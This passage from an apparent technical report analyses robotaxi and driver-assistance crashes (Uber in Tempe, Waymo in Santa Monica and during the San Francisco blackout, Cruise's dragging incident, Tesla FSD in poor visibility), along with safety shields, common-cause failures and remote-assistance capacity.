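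The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash, leading to inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

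This finding lists the safety driver first, but Uber's design had made that driver the main safeguard in an emergency. The software's emergency logic could not make up for a wrong prediction, because it used the same predicted path as the planner. As long as the software predicted that the pedestrian would stand still or travel along the next lane, it detected no emergency. This was a common-cause failure, in which one wrong prediction disabled both the plan and the check on it. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers with motorised dummies that did so, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

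After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, and left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the woman at 88 m and stopped the car in time, although the simulation repeated the crash that had prompted the changes. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

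### The collision near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last car in the queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead of it. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, which means she had already crossed most of its width. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

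The NTSB has not published the speed at impact. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo added that, according to its computer model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

That model is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) presented it as a higher standard than ordinary human driving because it excludes the errors that most often contribute to crashes. The model driver starts with the robotaxi's speed and position and differs only in how it responds once the danger is visible. If both braked equally hard, at 7 or 8 m/s², braking about 0.3 seconds sooner would explain the difference between impact speeds of 6 and 14 mph in Santa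 Monica.

Waymo has broader evidence that its cars respond well. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) simulated conflicts based on real fatal crashes. In 16 of them, Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for the model driver.

### Objections to the comparison

The comparison leaves out what a driver does before the child appears. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risks of a school drop-off, so the robotaxi should be compared with that driver, not with someone driving at the same speed. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

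Waymo's own figures support him. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so we can estimate the effect of a lower speed without knowing how hard the car braked. The robotaxi slowed from about 17 mph to 6 mph before impact, and 17² minus 6² is 253, just under 16². If it had begun braking at the same place from a little under 16 mph, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. The model driver would have slowed only to 14 mph, and 17² minus 14² is 93, so it could have stopped in time from about 9.6 mph. Waymo rounded its speeds, so the margins are uncertain, but a fairly small reduction in speed would have helped as much as the robotaxi's faster reaction.

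In an earlier study that Waymo described in 2022, its simulated car prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions by driving cautiously, without any urgent manoeuvre. For example, it slowed early to let another vehicle turn.

The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph one. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the robotaxi was probably speeding moments earlier. That doesn't follow, because a car can gain 2 mph over that distance by accelerating at less than 1 m/s², and the NTSB has not said how fast the robotaxi was going inside the slower zone. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to speed limits in school zones, unlike many human drivers,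 and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more.

Outsiders cannot settle the question from what Waymo has released. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US car-safety regulator, told Axios that the company should publish the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 93% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers have. That fleet-wide figure does not settle the question either, because Waymo's cars could be far safer than average overall and still drive too fast beside a queue of parents' cars.

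In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON, developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) says that the new model can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. The underlying paper, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), has seven authors, four of whom work at Waymo, but the company has made the research code available for others to test. The announcement includes no new estimate for Santa Monica, although an estimate from a model that includes anticipation could directly address Koopman's objection.

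Two federal investigations followed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened one on 28 January that covers about 3,067 vehicles. It is examining whether the robotaxi showed appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The NTSB, which is running the other investigation, is still determining the probable cause and plans to issue safety recommendations. Both investigations were open in June, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). NHTSA's November query, reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), concerns a separate problem.

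### Unrecognised danger or too little distance

In Tempe, the car detected the woman at 107 m and needed 42 m to stop, but it did not register an emergency until she was 22 m away. It ran out of distance only because it had spent more than four seconds predicting her path incorrectly.

According to Waymo, the car in Santa Monica recognised the girl at once but did not have enough distance to stop. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes just over 3 m of hard braking, so she must have come into view very close to the car, and better classification could not have helped much. With Uber's one-second delay, the car would have hit her at 17 mph, before it began braking, because it covers 7.6 m in a second at that speed.

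This answer assumes the danger was the girl herself. If the danger was a row of cars at drop-off time, with children getting out, it was visible well before she was. There is no public information on whether the robotaxi's software took that into account. The car was travelling 8 mph below the limit, but it had just turned a corner, so its speed doesn't show whether the software was keeping it slow as a precaution or the car was still accelerating.

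### Slowing down before anyone appears

Near a school, a shield could allow for hidden children and keep the car slow enough to stop if one appears, as some of the shields for blind junctions do for hidden cars. The table gives the highest speed from which a car can stop before reaching a child who appears a given distance ahead, if the car holds its speed during the response time and then brakes at 7 m/s².

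| Response time | Child appears 3 m ahead | 5 m ahead | 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 10.5 mph | 14.6 mph | 22.2 mph |
| 0.5 s | 8.6 mph | 12.5 mph | 19.8 mph |
| 1 s | 5.7 mph | 8.7 mph | 15.1 mph |

No practical speed would let the car stop in time in every case. To stop for a child who steps out 1 m ahead of the bumper, the car would have to be traveling at less than 5 mph, even with the fastest response in the table. The designer could instead aim for a speed at which any collision would probably be mild, but would then have to say how much risk of injury is acceptable.

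The risk of gridlock is a good reason not to require such caution everywhere, but it carries little weight near a school at drop-off time, where driving 100 m at 10 mph instead of 17 mph takes about nine seconds longer. A probabilistic shield could apply this caution selectively, without a special rule, if its model gave children a higher chance of emerging at certain places and times. Koopman suggests that the robotaxi could also have taken another route.

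It is hard to decide where the caution should begin and end. A posted limit is a crude guide, since the girl crossed only 12 m beyond the slowest zone, where the risk was surely much the same. A shield could use better clues, such as a queue of stopped cars, an open door or a crossing guard. But it would have to recognise them reliably, because slowing abruptly after mistaken detections would bring back the false alarms that worried Uber.

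A rule for schools would not have helped in Tempe, where the road was open and the nearest crosswalk was 116 m away. But there were still clues that pedestrians might cross. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and four signs warned pedestrians not to cross, which suggests that the city expected some to try. Uber had mapped the route in detail, including its signs, so its engineers could have marked the spot as one where people might step into the road and made the car approach more slowly until its sensors showed that the road was clear.

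## Fallback manoeuvres that added to the danger: San Francisco in 2023 and 2025

In two San Francisco cases, the fallback manoeuvre itself did harm, whereas in Tempe and Santa Monica the cars did not brake in time. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city, and some of Waymo's cars stood at junctions waiting for a remote worker to confirm that they could go.

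A fallback manoeuvre should bring the car to what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. When a component failed, a Cruise car's fallback was to pull over, slow gradually while avoiding junctions, or stop quickly in its lane, depending on how much of the system still worked. After a collision, separate rules determined whether it pulled over or stayed where it was.

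### A pedestrian thrown into the next lane

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the 2023 crash in a technical review that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released with parts blacked out. The empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman began to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her.

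| Time from robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 5.5 mph | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 s | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | The robotaxi starts to steer and brake |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi hits her |
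| 1.78 s | 0 mph | It stops |
| 1.83 s | 0 mph | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 s | 0 mph | It stops for good, 20 feet (6 m) further on |

When the woman landed, the robotaxi was 6.5 m from the point of impact. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could still have avoided her by braking at that instant, but it started braking half a second later. A human driver would almost certainly have been too slow as well, since even drivers who expect a hazard typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond.

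From as early as 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. But it compared each path only with the robotaxi's own and ignored the possibility that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide. When the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi was about 23 m from the point where it later hit her, judging by the speeds in the table. From 17.6 mph, it could have stopped in about 10 m with moderate braking of 3 m/s². These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi's collision with her may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's.

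Koopman also criticises the car's earlier acceleration. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down.

A shield could easily have missed the danger too. The shields described earlier check only for collisions that involve their own car. Cano Córdoba's crosswalk shield also has a 2 m/s limit for pedestrians, far below the Nissan's speed of nearly 10 m/s when it hit her. A designer can't sensibly allow for every pedestrian suddenly moving that fast, but the shield could slow the car when a collision happens or looks imminent in the next lane.

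### Why the robotaxi moved again

After detecting an impact, Cruise's software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to infer which side of the car had been hit. The woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from its laser scanners. They detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

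Cruise's rules required an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, and the car would then have stayed put. But the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, which counted as less severe and required the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car moved off to find another. Exponent identified the wrong impact location as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor.

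As in Tempe, the software had also had difficulty classifying her as a pedestrian, but this did not affect the fallback because Cruise's collision rules treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. The error was in the software's estimate of her position. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a system that monitored only for component failures would not have detected a problem.

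A shield that used the same tracked positions would probably have approved the pullover, because they did not show a person under the car, although a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. This is another common-cause failure. The car eventually stopped because of data from its wheel sensors, which did not depend on those positions. Its left front wheel slipped against her body 3.8 seconds after the impact. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel was turning so differently from the others that the software detected a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise it might have driven up to 100 feet (30 m) further while looking for a place to stop.

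### The case for waiting

Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. According to Cruise's interview notes, one of them had seen the woman flung onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps. A pause of about ten seconds might well have been enough for someone to tell the car to stay where it was.

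Waiting can also be dangerous, because a stationary car can block an ambulance or obstruct fast traffic. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have pushed Cruise towards moving quickly. Still, a short pause on a 25 mph street seems worth the small risk when the car has just hit something and cannot determine its exact position.

The rule has to be different for a collision than for an ordinary difficulty. If a sensor fails and the road around the car is clear, pulling over usually makes everyone safer. After a collision, an injured person is most likely to be close to the wheels, where the car's perception is least reliable, so pulling over can make a survivable injury much worse.

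### The recall and the suspension

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise reports that one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days after the suspension. NHTSA was also investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

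In November, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 cars. It used past driving data and simulations to estimate that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5% at one per 100 million. The crash therefore fits the higher rate better, although a single event is weak evidence.

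Even the optimistic figure would be a problem for a large fleet. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week by February 2026. A fault as frequent as Cruise estimated would occur in a fleet of that size once every two and a half weeks to six months.

Cruise developed a software update that it says would have kept the car still on 2 October. The recall report does not describe how the software determines when to keep the car still, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would also respond safely if, for example, a cyclist were under the rear of the car.

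### Waiting at dark traffic lights

Waiting for remote help works only if someone answers. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding, and it stays where it is until it gets an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

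Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and for the first few hours the cars crossed the affected junctions without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers began to slow. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

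Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the Commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that this total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it apparently mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

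Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings involved no long stop, so the system might have looked acceptable if each crossing were judged separately.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car so that other crews could get in. Waymo cars also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

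City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the combined two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while SFMTA found at least four such incidents. SFMTA also counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency concedes that city records are not designed to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that this effect is hard to separate from the disruption caused by the power cut.

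### How the requests piled up

Waymo has not published how many requests its remote team received or could handle, but an example shows how such a team can fail abruptly. Suppose the team can clear 10 requests a minute. It keeps up when 8 arrive each minute, but when 30 arrive, it falls another 20 behind every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait about 20 minutes.

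The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests drop back to 8 a minute, the team can clear only 2 waiting requests a minute on top of the new ones, so it needs 100 minutes to catch up. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars heading to a depot may also have had more dark junctions to cross.

Delays get longer even before the team reaches its limit, because requests arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and a single server handles them one at a time with randomly varying handling times, the average time from request to answer is

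T = 1 / (c − r)

Here c is the number of requests the team can clear per minute, and r is the average number that arrive each minute. The formula holds only while r is smaller than c.

| Requests per minute (capacity 10) | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30 seconds |
| 9 | 1 minute |
| 9.5 | 2 minutes |
| 9.9 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | No stable average, since the queue keeps growing |

On an ordinary day, requests from different cars are largely independent, so the total is predictable. If 800 cars each have a 1% chance of needing help in a given minute, the team receives 8 requests a minute on average and very rarely more than 16. A power cut affects all the cars at once. If it raises each car's chance to just under 4%, the average rises to 30 requests a minute and stays there until the lights come back or the cars leave the road.

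The queue in this example would eventually level off, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. It would stop growing once the cars still moving produced only 10 requests a minute, with about 270 cars moving and 530 standing still. On real streets, the stationary cars would also hold up traffic, which could cause other robotaxis to ask for help.

### Remote assistance as a shared resource

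Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents answer specific requests, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

That ratio may be enough when requests are rare. But if each answer took an agent one minute, all 70 agents would need about 12 minutes to answer a single request from each of the 829 cars in the outage area, and they couldn't help cars in any other city during that time. Waymo stresses that its signals typically reach an agent in 150 to 250 milliseconds, but a fast connection doesn't shorten a car's wait when every agent is busy.

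Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance. Capacity is one concern, and bad advice from remote agents is another. Every company in his inquiry claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but Markey's office says an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

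### What Waymo changed

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests rather than hire enough agents for the worst day. In the example, that would have taken three times the usual team, with most of them idle on most days. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and the cars there use this information to cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. If each car in the example sent requests only a quarter as often, the total would fall from 30 a minute to 7.5 and the team would keep up.

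Waymo has also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. On 20 December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the example, an alert within the first two minutes would leave about 40 cars waiting, a number the team could clear quickly if the company acted at once.

Fewer confirmations also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Waymo has not said how often an agent told a car to stay put at a dark signal, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection the checks gave. A regional setting adds a new risk because every car in the region depends on it. If staff mark the wrong area, or the setting lets cars proceed too readily, all of those cars change their behaviour at once. Applying the setting to a few cars first would expose some of these errors, but a blackout leaves little time to do so.

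### Safe for one car, unsafe for hundreds

A shield on each of the 829 cars would probably have allowed it to stand still, because a stationary car at a dark junction is unlikely to hit anyone. The shield's model contains the road users nearby, not an ambulance several streets away or hundreds of other robotaxis also standing still. The fleet could therefore block the city even if every car's guarantee held.

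The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Drivers can usually go round one stopped car and lose only a few seconds. Several stopped cars can block a junction, and several blocked junctions can leave an ambulance without a quick detour. A quarter of the 42 incidents SFMTA counted involved more than one driverless car.

Some rule therefore has to cover more than the single car. An operator could cap the number of cars that may wait at one junction, keep routes to hospitals and fire stations clear, or withdraw cars once the average wait passes a limit. Each car also needs something to do if nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to remain safe when a remote worker fails to respond, for example by pulling off the motorway. A robotaxi at a junction where the traffic lights have failed could cross when its turn came and then park if there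 was room.

The Cruise car should have done nearly the opposite. After a collision, a car that gets no answer from its remote team should normally stay where it is, because moving could injure someone its sensors have missed. At a dark signal with a clear view, moving on is often better for everyone. A fallback that always stops and asks for help, or always pulls over, will be wrong in one of these situations, so the software has to distinguish between them.

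Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. San Francisco wants compulsory emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. At the state level, CPUC staff took the smaller step of asking Waymo for more information about rider safety during operational disruptions, which the company supplied in May (CPUC, 2026).

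An earthquake could be much harder to manage than the power cut. It could damage roads, start fires and bring down the mobile network while the city needed its streets for evacuation. Without a network, the remote team could not clear any requests, however many agents were on duty, and Waymo could not tell its cars that they were in a blackout.

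## Degraded cameras: the investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how FSD behaves when sun glare, fog or airborne dust degrades its cameras. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in such conditions with FSD switched on, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian.

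By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and at least one injury, and NHTSA was examining six more incidents. On 18 March it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the number of vehicles under investigation as 3,203,754.

### Warnings that came too late

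Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. For this change, it developed a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

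A late warning is of little use to a supervising driver. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking. The car covers 60 m in that time and another 64 m while braking at 7 m/s², so the alert has to come more than four seconds before the car would reach the stopped vehicle. If the alert comes only one second before, the car hits the vehicle at full speed because the driver has not yet started braking.

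One advantage of the monitor is that it only has to recognise that the view is poor, not find the obstacle. It can often do this well before anything appears in the road. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it first appears, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert FSD hands over control. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

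The letter also asks about a 2024 change to the alert, when Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who has come to trust the system and is looking away from the road could easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to intervene.

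Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, because the distance FSD has driven in fog, dust and glare is not public. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Tesla took seven months to report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA announced a separate audit concerning numerous Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crash.

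### Tesla's reply

Tesla places responsibility on the driver. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, the company describes FSD as doing most of the driving while requiring the driver to stay attentive and intervene when necessary. The owner's manuals also tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

Tesla has been less cautious in its advertising. It posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". When another post shared a video in which FSD was said to struggle in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked Tesla whether these and 13 other public statements are accurate. In 2025 Tanya Topka, director of the agency's defects office, had already warned Tesla about a feature that seemed to encourage drowsy drivers to switch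 FSD on. She was concerned that it would lead people to rely too heavily on a system that needs constant supervision.

Tesla also began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

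In April 2025 Tesla announced a further improvement, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Even if it does, thick fog and dust remain a problem. Glare swamps the camera with light, and better processing may recover detail from the readings. But thick fog or dust blocks much of the light from a distant car before it reaches the lens, and processing cannot restore that light.

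Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the nine crashes, photon-counting and the design of the driver alerts. No recall appears to have followed by early December. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) described three more deadly crashes in which FSD or Tesla's simpler Autopilot was reportedly switched on. The federal records are redacted, so these crashes cannot simply be added to the nine.

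### When the policy and the shield miss the same hazard

NHTSA's documents describe a monitor and an alert, not a shield that overrides FSD's planned path. A shield might have helped, but not if it relied on the same cameras. Suppose low sun hides a stopped lorry from the object detector. The policy plans to hold its speed because its lane appears empty. The shield then applies a distance rule such as RSS, but its list of objects contains no vehicle in front, so it finds no violation and allows the plan. The shield's calculation is correct, but its safety proof applies only to a road without the lorry.

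The effect of such a common-cause failure on safety is easy to underestimate. The chance that both miss a hazard is

P(both miss) = P(policy misses) × P(shield misses, given that the policy has missed)

In a hypothetical case, the policy and the shield each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their faults are independent, the shield misses one in 1,000 of the hazards that the policy misses, so both miss one hazard in a million. If the shield instead misses 20% of the hazards that the policy misses, both miss one in 5,000, which is 200 times as many.

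| Share of the policy's misses that the shield also misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent faults) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The shield's own miss rate is one in 1,000 in the first three rows and can be the same in the fourth, so testing the shield alone would not distinguish the four rows.

Separate software does not guarantee independence either. Suppose five hazards in every 1,000 occur in strong glare. The policy and the shield run different programs on different cameras, and each misses a fifth of the hazards in glare and none of the others, or one hazard in 1,000 overall. If their errors in glare are independent of each other, both miss the same hazard in one of every 25 glare cases, which is one in 5,000 of all hazards. This is the same rate as in the 20% case, even though the two programs have only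 the driving conditions in common.

A developer could measure the overlap by collecting the hazards that the policy missed and running the shield on each of them. An overlap of 20% would show up after a few dozen misses. To show that the faults are close to independent, with 95% confidence that the overlap is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 policy misses, all of them caught by the shield. If the policy misses one hazard in 1,000, collecting that many misses would take about three million hazards, which would have to include fog, dust and glare in realistic proportions.

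The supervising driver is a second check in a Tesla. In clear weather this check is fairly independent, because a software error does not affect the driver's eyes. It is less independent in fog or low sun, which impair both the cameras and human sight. If the driver is looking at a phone, there is no second check in any weather.

### Monitoring the health of the sensors

A monitor can prevent poor visibility from causing a joint failure if it detects the poor visibility itself, but its sensitivity is hard to choose. Suppose the view is too poor in 1% of driving minutes, and the monitor catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 2% of the good ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about two in three are false. Drivers soon learn to ignore such a monitor. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more real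 cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla for these counts, and for any cases in which its efforts to reduce needless braking made the system miss more real conditions.

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) connected a sensor monitor to a shield and fed the car false data in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The car had a simple lidar, which measured distances with 72 laser beams. The software assigned a risk between 0 and 1 to each of three warning signs: departure from the planned curve, an imminent collision, and unusual lidar readings. To judge the lidar readings, it compared the 72 distances with their averages in clean data, taking into account how they usually vary together. When the combined risk was high, the shield intervened, for example by limiting speed or adding braking. It blended its command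 with the policy's instead of replacing it.

In the lidar test, the researchers overwrote a block of beams so that a solid object seemed to stand 4 m ahead. The false object appeared in five-second bursts, once every 30 seconds. In a second test, they added errors of up to half the full range to the steering or acceleration commands, on the same schedule. They counted an attack as successful if the car crashed or left the road within three seconds after a burst.

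| Condition | Successful runs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85% | – |
| False lidar object | 80% | 11% |
| False control commands | 68% | 34% |

The car coped fairly well with the false object, but this was the easier kind of sensor fault to handle. The false readings also fed into the time-to-collision calculation, so two of the three warning signs indicated a need for caution. Needless braking has its own risks, but it does not drive the car into a hidden obstacle. Tesla's crashes involved the opposite fault, since FSD failed to detect vehicles that were there.

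If the researchers had erased a real car from the lidar data instead, the time to collision would have looked safe, and the altered scan might have resembled an ordinary empty road. The monitor could then have missed the fault as well. Even a monitor that was certain might not have been enough, because of the way Wasif and colleagues combine the risks:

R = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

Here r₁ to r₃ are the three risks, and the weights w₁ to w₃ add up to 1. If the weights are equal, a sensor risk of 1 gives a total of only one third when the other two risks are 0. The system learns its weights, so the actual total may differ, but a shield with this formula needs a low threshold to act on a sensor fault alone.

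### Wider margins and lower speeds

A shield can also treat every measurement as less certain when the view is poor. If the cameras place a lorry 60 m ahead and glare makes that estimate uncertain by 15 m, the shield should assume the lorry is 45 m ahead. This works for objects that the cameras detect imprecisely, but not for a lorry they miss altogether, because there is no estimate to adjust.

To cover missed objects, the shield has to assume that a stopped vehicle may stand just beyond the distance at which the cameras work reliably. Some shields make the same assumption about cars hidden behind buildings, but fog hides the road in every direction. The car must therefore be able to stop within the cameras' reliable range. The table gives the highest speed at which it can do so with braking at 7 m/s², first when the software brakes after half a second, then when a supervising driver brakes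 after two seconds.

| Reliable viewing distance | Software brakes (0.5 s) | Driver brakes (2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 30 mph | 17 mph |
| 50 m | 52 mph | 36 mph |
| 100 m | 76 mph | 58 mph |

The last column applies to a supervised system whose software may have missed the obstacle, and it holds only if the driver can see the obstacle at that distance.

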